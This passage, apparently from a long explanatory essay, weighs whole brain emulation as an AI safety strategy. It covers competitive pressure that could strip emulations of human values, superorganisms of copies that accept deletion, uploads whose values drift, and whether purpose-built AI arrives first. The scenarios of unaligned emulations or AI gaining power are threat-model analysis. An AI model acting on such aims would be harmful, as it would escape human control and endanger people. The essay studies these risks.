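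One reader objected that any capable system that deals with people will model them in detail, whether or not it shares their goals. The author replied that having a model of someone is different from using it to make decisions. That answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a useful model of a person's goals would have to include the rest of that person's mind.

The author would train the imitation to predict what a person does next, but predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. Suppose a woman could answer a question in any of a thousand ways. She only has to give one answer, but a network is scored on the probability it assigned to the answer she chose, so to score well it has to estimate how likely each of the thousand was. Training might therefore produce a network that is more capable than she is and has learned to imitate her, and nobody could be sure how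 it would behave in other circumstances.

The proposed solution is to give the network detailed recordings from her brain, which would make her easier to predict. Recordings from just before she speaks largely reveal what she will say, so the network might learn only to detect decisions she has already made. To prevent this, the trainers would gradually give it older recordings, so that it had to do more of the deciding itself. They would also start with an untrained network instead of an existing language model, so that a failed imitation probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the woman.

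The biggest obstacle, according to the author, is that the network must learn to imitate the person without predicting the outside world. Suppose she is waiting for an email from a colleague. What she types in ten minutes will depend on the email, so a network working from old recordings would have to predict the colleague as well. To prevent this, the trainers would have to supply every outside influence on her behaviour as an input, which would require a very carefully controlled environment. The author is not sure how difficult that would be.

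The author also expects such an imitation to improve more slowly with added computing power than ordinary AI does. For it to keep up, developers would probably have to pause more dangerous kinds of AI research. Critics of the plan add that even perfect emulations of some people would be dangerous. The author would emulate at least ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the rest could restrain any who turned out badly. This works only if no emulation gains a decisive lead in speed or computing power before the others can act.

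### High impact and low feasibility

Mineault and colleagues report that participants at a workshop identified emulation as potentially the neuroscience approach with the greatest impact on AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. This was apparently the event described in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours and sorted their ideas into six groups. Besides emulation, these included studying how humans form values and using brain implants or sensors to give an AI a reward signal. Small teams ranked the groups of ideas by impact, feasibility and development time.

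The ranking is weak evidence about how much emulation would help, because participants were instructed to assume that each approach was guaranteed to succeed and to ignore how long it would take. Anyone who assumes a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person has already assumed most of what the safety argument needs to prove. The low score for feasibility fits better with other evidence. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from an earlier estimate that mapping a human connectome with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. They think newer optical methods might reduce this to less than $1 billion, but a connectome alone would lack much of what an emulation needs.

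### Safer than the alternative

Few of the objections so far defeat the more modest claim that emulation would be safer than whatever developers would otherwise build. Mineault and colleagues point out that this relative safety would be enough to make emulations an improvement. People know that humans can be cruel, but they also have thousands of years of experience living with them. An emulation of a flawed but ordinary person might well be safer than a purpose-built system whose goals nobody understood.

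Mineault and colleagues prefer to copy only selected human qualities, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, and to leave out the known faults. This would avoid having to choose one supposedly exemplary person to copy, but it gives up much of the advantage of emulation, because designers would again have to decide which qualities make people safe and find out how the brain produces them.

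80,000 Hours also gives a mixed assessment. It suggests that emulations might be more interpretable than other AI, because people have so much experience with human minds, but it warns that values could become permanently fixed. Emulations would not age or die, so a group of them that gained power could pursue the same aims for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian state. Interpretability might help people notice that the group's aims were bad, but this would be of little use once nobody could remove the group from power. And if the developers had copied someone with a serious moral blind spot, a more accurate emulation would preserve that blind spot more faithfully.

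Emulation might also add a danger without removing the one it was meant to prevent. If purpose-built AI eventually became more capable than emulations, people would have to survive the arrival of both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to purpose-built AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that an emulation era carries a 5% risk. Emulating people first would lower the total risk only if the emulations then reduced the risk from purpose-built AI to less than about 16%. They might do so by solving the safety problem in time, as Dalrymple's plan intends.

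Whether to speed up emulation research also depends on whether emulations could arrive before other advanced AI. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has run workshops on emulation, reports that forecasts of advanced AI arriving sooner have led some people to consider accelerating emulation, in the hope that aligned software minds would reduce the danger from unaligned ones. Its announcement of the *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* also mentions earlier concerns that the neuroscience might help AI developers without improving safety, and notes that no consensus emerged. 80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and thinks the research would make emulation substantially more likely to come first. But it is not sure that speeding up the technology would be good overall.

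Max Schons, who led the 2025 review of the field, began studying emulation mainly because he hoped to reduce the risks from advanced AI. He thought AI models might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from brains. He writes in his 2026 essay that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing. He still wants researchers to build emulations, for reasons that apply even if other advanced AI comes first. Researchers could use emulations to study how brains compute, and might be able to try some mental-health experiments on a computer before running them on living subjects.

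## The case that competition would strip emulations of human traits

Even if emulations start out with a decent person's values, as the safety argument requires, those values could vanish from the population without anyone wanting them to. If some emulations do the same work more cheaply because they lack a human trait, employers will run more copies of them and fewer of the others. Over time, competition would remove traits that cost more than they earn, including some that people may care about a great deal.

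Hanson assumes that engineers can make only limited tweaks to an em's mind, so this process couldn't go far during the period he forecasts. Writers who expect ems to lose their human traits think the tweaks would soon improve. Engineers would then have a reason to keep going after removing the irrelevant features.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose engineers produce a version of the emulated accountant that has no wish to chat with colleagues. It needs about 9% less computing power for the same work, so a firm can run 10% more copies on the same hardware. At first there is one of these pared-down accountants for every 99 ordinary ones. In each round of copying, each pared-down accountant leaves 10% more copies than an ordinary one, so the ratio of pared-down to ordinary accountants grows by a factor of 1.1. After n rounds the ratio is (1/99) × 1.1^n.

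The two versions are equally common when 1.1^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. After another 48 rounds, the pared-down version makes up 99% of the population. Even if it started as one accountant in a million, the pared-down version would reach half the population in about 145 rounds.

The calendar time needed for 48 rounds depends on the length of each round. If each round lasted as long as one doubling of Hanson's em economy, about a month, 48 rounds would take four years, longer than his whole em era. But firms can replace old copies without waiting for the economy to grow. If they chose their workers again every subjective year, and ems ran at a thousand times human speed, 48 rounds would take about two and a half weeks.

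The example assumes that copies inherit the trait, that costs stay fixed and that nobody intervenes. Inheritance is nearly guaranteed, because a copied program keeps its edits. Costs are less certain to stay fixed. If unsociable accountants are cheaper only in jobs without clients, they will lose their advantage once they have filled those jobs, and both versions will persist. Governments or the ems might also intervene.

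In this argument, how quickly an edited emulation spreads depends only on how much money the edit saves. A version without leg circuits would spread at the same rate as a version without affection for its children if both were equally cheap. The cheapest version would then become the starting point for the next edit, so engineers might soon be comparing each new version with workers who had already lost many human traits.

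Competition could also change ems abruptly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a market so competitive that wages only just cover an em's hardware and other running costs. A new lineage that earned slightly more from the same hardware could afford higher rent and would bid it up until ems who depended on their wages could no longer pay. Shulman expects such a market to force ems to adopt edits that raise productivity, even if those edits also made them more likely to go insane or changed their values.

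In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's group saw a similar loss in the RNA of a virus, which they copied repeatedly in a solution that supplied everything needed for copying. Shorter molecules copied faster, and the RNA no longer had to infect a cell, so after 74 transfers it had lost 83% of its original length. *Technology will destroy human nature* applies the comparison to AI systems and warns that those without any concern for human life might defeat those built to protect it. The comparison fits ems less well. Spiegelman's RNA only had to be copied, whereas an em has to do a job that someone will pay for, so competition should preserve whatever the job requires.

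### Traits that employers might remove

Hanson suggests in his book that ems might accept edits that suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexuality, and expects employers to want this suppression almost as soon as there are ems.

He also expects them to want the effect of stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but can be addictive and harm their health. An em has no body to damage, and engineers could apply the effect to chosen parts of its brain, switch it off at will, and restore a backup if anything went wrong. Alexander fears that ems would become unable to let their minds drift at work, because an em that began to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a larger dose.

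Alexander's most worrying example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. An em that controlled its own stimulation might stop caring about leisure. If its employer controlled the stimulation instead, the em could be made to want nothing except the task in front of it. He thinks a worker whose boss controls her reward centre is worse off than a slave. The boss might also get more work out of her than out of a slave, because she would want to do it.

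West, a reader of Caplan's, pointed out that engineers could look for such edits by experimenting on copies. One reader says Hanson's book argues that brains are too fragile for random changes to produce much progress, but disagrees because some people still function after surgeons have removed half of their brain. But those patients show only that brains can survive large changes, and engineers need changes that make a brain work better.

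Existing drugs are stronger evidence, because they let people dampen a desire or sharpen attention without understanding the circuits involved. But they don't show that a permanently focused worker would produce more over a whole career, and Hanson's point about the value of breaks and mind-wandering is a reason to doubt that one would.

### Whether an unsociable worker would be a better worker

In a debate on Hanson's blog about how much of a mind a job needs, one reader proposed that much of human behaviour serves to maintain relationships, form alliances and find a way around the world. An em worker could do without these concerns, and would probably be more efficient. Engineers could remove love, hate and sexual urges, along with the visual system if the task wasn't visual, and reward the em directly for finishing its work.

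Another reader answered that ems, like human employees, would have to deal with colleagues, bosses, clients and the public. Even an em with no physical tasks might need spatial abilities, because people may reason about abstract problems by picturing what would happen in a situation. The same reader thought love and hate had many uses. Whatever allows someone to love a spouse may also attach her to her firm and help her understand obligation and betrayal. As for the direct reward, people already feel rewarded when they finish a task or hear praise from their boss.

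A later comment contrasted bank clerks, who maintained relationships with customers, with cash machines, which don't. It also described an engineer who designs a part to a specified weight and performance and has little need for friends while doing so. The cash machine shows that a business can sometimes reorganise a job so that it no longer needs social skill. But cash machines weren't made by removing parts of a clerk's mind, so they provide very little evidence about whether the rest of that mind would still work.

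The readers also disagreed about whether ems would stay separate. One expected firms to connect neurons in different ems, producing large networks that were neither individuals nor one person with a very big brain. The objection was that software engineers usually keep programs separate and let them exchange only specified kinds of messages, so that they can replace one program without disturbing the others. Someone replied that the messages could themselves be neural signals.

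The argument that emulations would need social ability is convincing for managers and salesmen, but much less so for someone who designs parts to a specification. Competition might therefore produce a mixed population, with social minds in some jobs and narrow ones in others. Even if every job needed social skill, competition might not preserve the kindness that makes people safe to live with, because a salesman can read his customers well without caring about them, and an employer might prefer him that way.

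### Copies that accept deletion

Most people want to go on living, and Shulman argues that competition would act against this wish in particular. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

One advantage comes from how much a person's productivity varies. Someone may work best for an hour after a good night's sleep, and get much less done when she is tired, distracted or bored. A superorganism could save an em in its most productive state and start all its short-lived copies, or spurs, from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the superorganism could save a new state after the em had learned what the job required, and divide the rest of the work among copies of that state.

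Superorganisms could also improve through trial and error. They could teach copies of the same em in thousands of different ways, test the results, use the most successful copies as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Most edits to the brain itself would produce impaired or mentally ill ems, so experimenters would need to discard many failures for each success. Shulman expects the advantage to grow if the methods work only on copies of the em they were developed on, because competitors could not use those methods.

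Some people might already accept such a life. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Unlike the traveller, a deleted em would have no successor, only copies that share an ancestor with her. Other ems might consider deletion death and still accept it, as a soldier may accept death for her country. Such an em might be willing to be deleted a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

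Even an em that cared only about its own descendants would have a reason to change their values. Suppose it plans to make two copies and cares equally about both. It will usually get more of what it wants if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself.

Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less across a nation. Making every member share the same values may have large drawbacks, because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. A group that keeps restarting from one saved em also loses what the copies learned in different jobs. The em that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist in that job. Evolution has long selected for people's loyalty to their teams, so increasing that loyalty further might somewhat reduce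 their mental agility.

Hanson thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such contracts would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but he expects far less selection than a superorganism would need. He later added that all the workers in one line of work might be copies of a single highly trained em, which would help them coordinate a little better.

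Hanson's reply is a good argument against superorganisms the size of a civilisation, but it gives less reason to think ems would keep their wish to survive. A contract can require a copy to accept deletion, but someone must enforce it if the copy changes its mind, so copies that never object would be cheaper to employ.

To show how dangerous such ems might be to others, Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who want to live. A superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies once it had built more hardware, so it might regard the loss as ordinary turnover. Mutual deterrence might therefore not protect its neighbors.

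### Handing over thought, and perhaps consciousness

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how human minds could disappear without anyone deleting a trait, as uploads gradually hand their thinking over to outside programs. In a passage quoted in *Technology will destroy human nature*, an upload asks why it should know arithmetic when it can "buy time on Arithmetic-Modules Inc." to do its accounts. It could also hire a professional language module.

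Suppose an emulated accountant replaces parts of her mind one at a time. She stops running her own circuits for arithmetic to save money. Next she buys a module that writes to her clients better than she does, and eventually one that makes better choices about which clients to take. Each purchase makes sense by itself. By the end, the business still files tax returns and earns money, but if none of the modules is conscious, there may be nobody left who experiences anything. Biological people are partly protected from this because they can't replace pieces of their own thinking so easily. *Technology will destroy human nature* treats this inability as one of the limits on change that technology may remove.

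Alexander describes the same process in a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother needs a car to take her child to football practice. The company replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Then banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the customers become firms that move raw materials for other firms. Every step raises profits. If the rest of the economy does the same, it may keep growing without benefiting anyone. Alexander takes the idea from the writer Nick Land, and considers a world of fully edited ems almost the same thing.

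In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considers consciousness the most serious thing uploads could lose. Some theories hold that consciousness arises from the way parts of the brain interact. If they are right, an upload with the same interactions might be conscious too. But the science is unsettled, and an upload might have emotions less pleasant than a person's, or no experiences at all. Baum thinks this uncertainty is a reason not to upload anyone yet.

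His warning covers even a perfectly faithful emulation. Competition adds a further risk, because an em that was conscious when it started running might not stay conscious after many edits. Still, competition removes a trait only if removing it saves money. If consciousness comes with the brain's way of processing information, an employer can't save money by removing consciousness while keeping the processing. Consciousness would disappear only if cheaper modules did the same jobs in some other way, as in Bostrom's scenario. Employers probably wouldn't notice the change, because they would compare only the finished work, such as tax returns.

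### Regulation, monopoly and coordination

A government could stop pared-down ems from taking over without banning them. In the accountant example, a tax that made each pared-down copy 10% more expensive would cancel the copies' advantage and keep their share of the population steady. But the government would have to detect the edits and keep raising the tax as engineers found further savings.

Shulman doubts that one country could keep such rules for long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries start with equal economies. One allows pared-down ems and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other bans them and doubles its output every five weeks. After a year, the permissive country's economy would be about six times as large. The stricter country might then abandon its rules, or its rival might be strong enough to impose its own rules. If growth were slower, the gap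 would take longer to open, and governments would have more time to agree on a treaty.

One proposal for making uploads more intelligent shows why a treaty might be necessary. Engineers would make many altered copies of an upload, keep those that did best on intelligence tests, and repeat the process. Because they would understand the brain poorly, they would probably change the uploads' values as well. One suggested safeguard is to leave a long time between generations, so that the improved uploads could work out how to limit further value drift. Another is to stop once the uploads were only slightly more intelligent than people, and let them work on safe AI. Either plan requires coordination among everyone able to run the process, since a group that ignored the limit could get ahead.

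The author therefore thinks that heavy regulation or a monopoly on the technology would be safer than making it widely available. A monopoly might also choose better people to upload. Early scanning would probably be dangerous, so it would attract people who tolerate high risks. Those willing to experiment on their own copies would also have to accept creating many damaged minds. Neither group is likely to be especially cautious. But a monopoly run by people with bad values could do great harm, with no competitor to restrain it.

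Shulman's superorganisms, groups of coordinating copies, might also help preserve human values. If a group kept replacing its members with fresh copies of one saved em, their values would have little time to drift. A government could staff its police with such copies, perhaps one for every other resident, and enforce limits on editing and copying. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of inspectors, with copies loyal to each side. The teams could exchange only short, public messages and return regularly to their saved state, so that neither country learned secrets useful in an attack.

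Shulman notes that a worldwide authority with a uniform police force could end the competition that strips ems of their human traits, but could also enforce bad values permanently. He concludes that people might do best to select and test the first ems carefully for benevolence, before competition has changed them much. That would give any later authority a better chance of starting with humane values, though the authority would have to form before competition undid the selection.

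### Whether the change would be bad

Hanson isn't sure that such changes should alarm anyone. He told Caplan he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. But he thinks Alexander undervalues people who are absorbed in their work. Hanson argues that most of the people admired today are workaholics, so it would be odd to find no value in similar ems. In his book, he advises readers who dislike the em world to first consider it from its residents' point of view, including what they enjoy and take pride in. Foragers would have disliked much about farming, and farmers would have disliked much about industrial life.

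Alexander accepts that the present would have horrified people's ancestors, but he doesn't think it follows that people today should approve of every future change. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, and Alexander would defend his own values against it even while admitting that they are provincial. Hanson's advice is also weak because almost any population will approve of the values it ends up with, especially if its employers can edit what it enjoys. A comment under the post *A world of competing human emulations* makes a similar point about individuals, who tend to approve of their own past changes because they judge them by their present values.

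The comparison with workaholics also works better for early ems than for possible later ones. A devoted surgeon has reasons for working, such as concern for her patients or pride in her skill. An em that wants to work only because its employer has set its reward switch may produce the same results without any of those reasons. Hanson's answer applies to people like the surgeon, but it doesn't show that the edited em would be equally valuable.

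Hanson has more recently worried that competition is too weak. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that the world's cultures now vary less and face less selection than they did centuries ago, so their norms can drift away from what a society needs to sustain itself. He sees falling fertility as one likely result, and expects innovation to eventually stop as populations shrink, though human-level AI or ems might arrive before then. Stronger competition among ems might correct norms that threaten their survival, but it would favour kindness or a love of music only where these traits helped ems survive and multiply.

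## The case that purpose-built AI would arrive first and do better

In most arguments about competition among emulations, the rivals are other emulations. But a purpose-built system that prepared tax returns more cheaply than even the most pared-down emulated accountant would take the work from all of them. People who expect this make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that purpose-built AI will arrive before emulations, that it will be a better design for most work than a copied brain, and that emulation research will help AI developers long before it produces an emulated person.

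### Which would arrive first

Mapping a brain looks much cheaper than it did a few years ago. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated what it would take to map the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Schons reports that 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to correct the software's tracing errors, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

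Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method in Dalrymple's plan, lets them use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein tags so software can tell it from its neighbours. Google's PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. That alone would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million, so the $100 million figure depends on the other advances too.

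A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. By simple extrapolation, Schons puts the cost of the first human connectome at about $100 billion. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives a similar figure for electron microscopy but only about $4 billion for expansion microscopy. With existing equipment, an expansion scan would take one microscope 900,000 years. The memo assumes that engineers could combine the best tissue preparation with a type of microscope that is 56 times faster but can't yet resolve enough detail, in which case 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. Many of these estimates were produced with the help of a language model, and the memo describes them as rough.

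A map is only part of an emulation. Schons thinks researchers could emulate a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. He guesses that, if they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His main cost guess for a human emulation is lower than his own extrapolation for the first human connectome alone, so it seems to assume that scanning gets cheaper. The Allen Institute, where a co-author of the 2025 review works, also puts human emulation a few decades away.

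Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide. The largest complete brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers just over 166,000 neurons and took a decade of collaboration. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

Purpose-built AI is already on sale. By the memo's figures, a leading language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. PATHFINDER is also purpose-built AI, and emulation researchers rely on it for work that once took experts many hours per neuron. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but even the 20-year limit is slightly earlier than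 Schons's date for a human emulation if things go fairly well.

Better AI would also speed up emulation, though probably not enough for emulation to arrive first. Schons doubts that AI can accelerate the whole process, because much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry determines how long that takes. The memo's author estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Researchers would have to work out the brain's update rules, test the method on a mouse, and then scan a person. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments on them can begin. If everything worked the first time, the project might take six months.

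The memo also describes Schons's dates as those for a frozen emulation, one that can't learn. That seems too harsh, since Schons lists changes in wiring among the components that any viable emulation needs. But if the update rules prove difficult, his dates are too early. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments spent as much on emulation as companies now spend on AI. Otherwise, AI seems very likely to come first.

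### Why a copied brain might be a worse design

Evolution had to build the brain from living cells and run it on about 20 watts. Nerve fibres carry signals far more slowly than wires, and the brain can learn only in ways its chemistry allows. The memo's author adds that much of the brain's activity has little to do with abstract thought. An emulated accountant would inherit all these compromises, while someone designing an AI system for tax returns could avoid them.

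An emulation would keep the brain's slow, crowded layout but lose the low energy use that the brain's compromises helped achieve. The brain uses little energy because its supply was limited. Flourish, an AI start-up, claims that a single server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). An emulation would probably need thousands of such cards, because it would have to calculate what living cells do through chemistry.

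Strictly, this argument proves only that the best design open to engineers who can copy a brain is at least as good as the best copy, because they can also consider every other design. That would be true even if the brain were superb. It doesn't follow that anyone will find a better design, or find it soon, or that one system will be better at everything.

For some tasks, such as arithmetic, engineers long ago found better designs than the brain's. They are likely to do the same for much other abstract work, such as preparing tax returns, because evolution did not select for it. The argument is less convincing for skills such as reading a client's mood. Human ancestors depended on that kind of skill for a very long time, so evolution, despite its limits, may have found a good solution.

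Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from the brain's history. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes all contain many details that have adapted to one another, and people seldom redesign such systems from scratch because adapting an existing one is much easier. He considers the human mind one of the most intricate of these systems. The economy has also adapted to human minds, so he expects new minds that inherit most of their detail to have a strong advantage.

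Hanson has an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox on whether emulations or other AI will control more computing power. They will settle it when machine intelligence of human level or better routinely controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. If emulations, or systems closely derived from them, control most of the machines' share, Fox will pay Hanson what $3,000 invested in a stock-market index fund at the time of the bet is then worth. Otherwise Hanson will pay Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then, for example because nobody can tell what controls a computer. They later agreed to decide borderline cases by asking whether the winning systems are closer to an emulation of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms found in AI journals when they made the bet.

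Neither Hanson nor Fox has won the bet yet, but language models have made Fox's side look better. They have learned a great deal of detail about human thought and the economy from what people write, without anyone scanning a brain. Hanson could therefore lose the bet, and his $3,000, even if he is right that successful new minds must inherit human detail.

Paring down an emulation would make it more competitive, but only up to a point. Engineers who understand a circuit well enough to remove it safely can often write a replacement that works better, and after enough replacements the emulation would be hard to distinguish from purpose-built AI.

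Emulations also might not keep the jobs where their disadvantage against AI was smallest. A human worker can remain employed beside better machines because nobody can convert her into a machine. But the owner of an emulation's hardware can run an AI system on it instead, and has no reason to run the emulation unless it earns more. It might earn more where customers want a particular person's judgement or company. According to the memo, any case for emulations has to rest on such uses.

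The memo also argues that purpose-built AI would be easier to trust, because developers choose its structure, can inspect its internal states and have spent years learning to test such systems. A slightly inaccurate emulation might be, in effect, a drunk or insane person. These are real advantages, but engineers can inspect every number inside a language model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

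### Useful parts before a whole person

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a push towards emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain. Such a system could be powerful without having human motives, and its builders might not understand it well enough to give it better ones.

A 2026 post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, uses this worry to argue against the whole field. The author appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT. The author's replies to readers cite TsviBT's notes, and a commenter calls him a co-author of the logical induction paper, which Benson-Tilsen helped to write. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

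Benson-Tilsen thinks a complete human emulation would probably be worth its risks, because it would be a capable mind with roughly human values. But he objects to the research that must come first. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach, record or model than others, so researchers would have useful partial emulations long before they had a complete one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might count as one. AI companies would combine these parts with their own methods, because their business is finding uses for such things. He concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress would end up in that range.

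Researchers might try to avoid the danger by leaving out the update rules. Benson-Tilsen answers that the result might behave like a person for half a minute or so but couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. He thinks it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have. Filling the gaps with machine learning might make the emulation more capable and less human, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as the human one does.

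He also argues that anyone who hopes an emulation will protect people from dangerous AI must believe it could do something important that AI can't. If so, its builders would have learned how to put that ability into a computer, probably some time before the emulation was complete, and others could use what they had learned.

How far this is true depends on how separable the ability is from the rest of the brain. If it emerges only when most of the brain works together, there may be no useful part to take until emulation is nearly complete, and AI developers will have little time to exploit that part if a full emulation soon follows. One reader pointed out that full access to the numbers inside language models has not produced a theory of intelligence, and suggested that a scanned brain might be just as unrevealing. Benson-Tilsen argues that developers wouldn't need a theory, because they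 could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it much larger and train it. Nobody knows whether a copied cortex would improve with size and training as artificial networks do.

He names Flourish as a company that would use such results. According to his post, it has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". SiliconANGLE, citing Wired, reports the same sum and a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the $500 million. The founders, a former Amazon executive and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, plan a laboratory with electron microscopes. Researchers there will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons thought to be important for processing information.

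Flourish's main stated aim is AI that uses much less power, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It also plans to release a model that can learn continuously, which is one of the abilities Benson-Tilsen worries about. The company is good evidence that investors will pay for ideas taken from the brain. But it is building its own laboratory, so it may not depend much on emulation researchers. By the memo's estimate, those researchers receive only tens of millions of dollars a year in total.

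The memo gives a much lower estimate of the harm, measured as how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. The central guess is that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. More cautious and more generous guesses give a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

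The 3% is based partly on the history of AI. The brain influenced early neural networks and the networks used for image recognition, but according to the memo, it had no meaningful influence on most recent advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sometimes ideas moved from computer science to neuroscience. Computer scientists published a method called temporal-difference learning in 1988, and almost a decade later neuroscientists found that dopamine signals resembled it.

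Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet learned enough to offer much. If he is right, the past is a poor guide to what would happen once researchers could emulate a mouse. The memo's figure is also an average over projects that mostly achieve little, whereas he is asking about a project that comes close to succeeding. Both could be right, since a typical grant might bring AGI forward by a day and a breakthrough by years.

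Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, would help safety more than it would help AI developers. A commenter on the 2026 post, evidently Byrnes, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at complete emulation, but not about wiring maps. He believes the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which scientists can study and have studied in small pieces. A map of the whole brain would add little, he thinks, because it shows what an animal has learned by a given moment, not how it learns.

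Byrnes attributes human drives, including feelings such as loneliness and compassion, to a few thousand distinct groups of neurons outside the cortex. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate would need centuries to finish. A connectome could show them which groups to study first, and might help AI developers work out what makes people kind.

Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that a connectome alone would speed up AI, but he is suspicious because safety researchers have often promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, with bad results. Byrnes replies that a poor record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all. Byrnes has the better argument about wiring maps, because a map can be useful for safety without revealing how the brain learns. But he expects even a basic human connectome only around 2040 or 2050, which may be too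 late to affect the first AGI.

### A second transition

If emulations did come first, purpose-built AI would probably still follow, which Bostrom calls a second transition. Emulations would lower the total risk only if they reduced the risk of that transition by more than the risk they added.

Fast emulations might help by watching AI systems more closely than people can and by thinking longer about each new one. They could also do AI research. If safety research and AI development both ran a thousand times faster, their relative progress would not change, and biological governments would have much less time to react. Safety research would progress relative to AI development if development still had to wait for chips and long training runs while safety researchers mainly needed time to think. This advantage depends on speed, and the memo's author expects early emulations to run at no more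 than about five times human speed.

Competition might also have changed the emulations by then. Emulations that employers had selected for output might be good at building AI but care little about protecting biological people from it. And if purpose-built AI comes first, as seems likely, emulations could not help anyone prepare for it.

### If governments halted AI development

The memo describes one situation in which emulations could still matter. In it, AGI arrives, governments recognise the danger and agree to stop developing it further, and researchers use the AI they already have to build emulations. Trusted emulations might then have time to do useful work before anyone builds something much more capable.

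Even then, early funding for emulation would help only if the agreement collapsed in the short period between when emulations would arrive with the funding and when they would arrive without it. If the agreement collapsed sooner, emulations would be too late either way. If it lasted longer, they would arrive in time without the extra money.

Suppose the agreement has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing, emulations take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The funding then raises the chance that emulations arrive before the agreement collapses by approximately e^(−hT) × hΔ. This increase is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo's author takes T as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, which gives an increase of at most about 0.9 percentage points.

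Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the author uses 0.3 percentage points instead. The author also guesses that there is a 1% chance that governments halt AI and emulations are useful, and that having emulations in time would then cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. The 1% is the easiest figure to dispute. If governments had already agreed to a halt, and emulations had a 50% chance of being useful, the estimate would be 50 times higher.

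If development halted before AGI, researchers would have to build emulations without AGI's help. On Schons's main guess, the agreement to halt would have to last about 22 years. Assuming, for illustration, that it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

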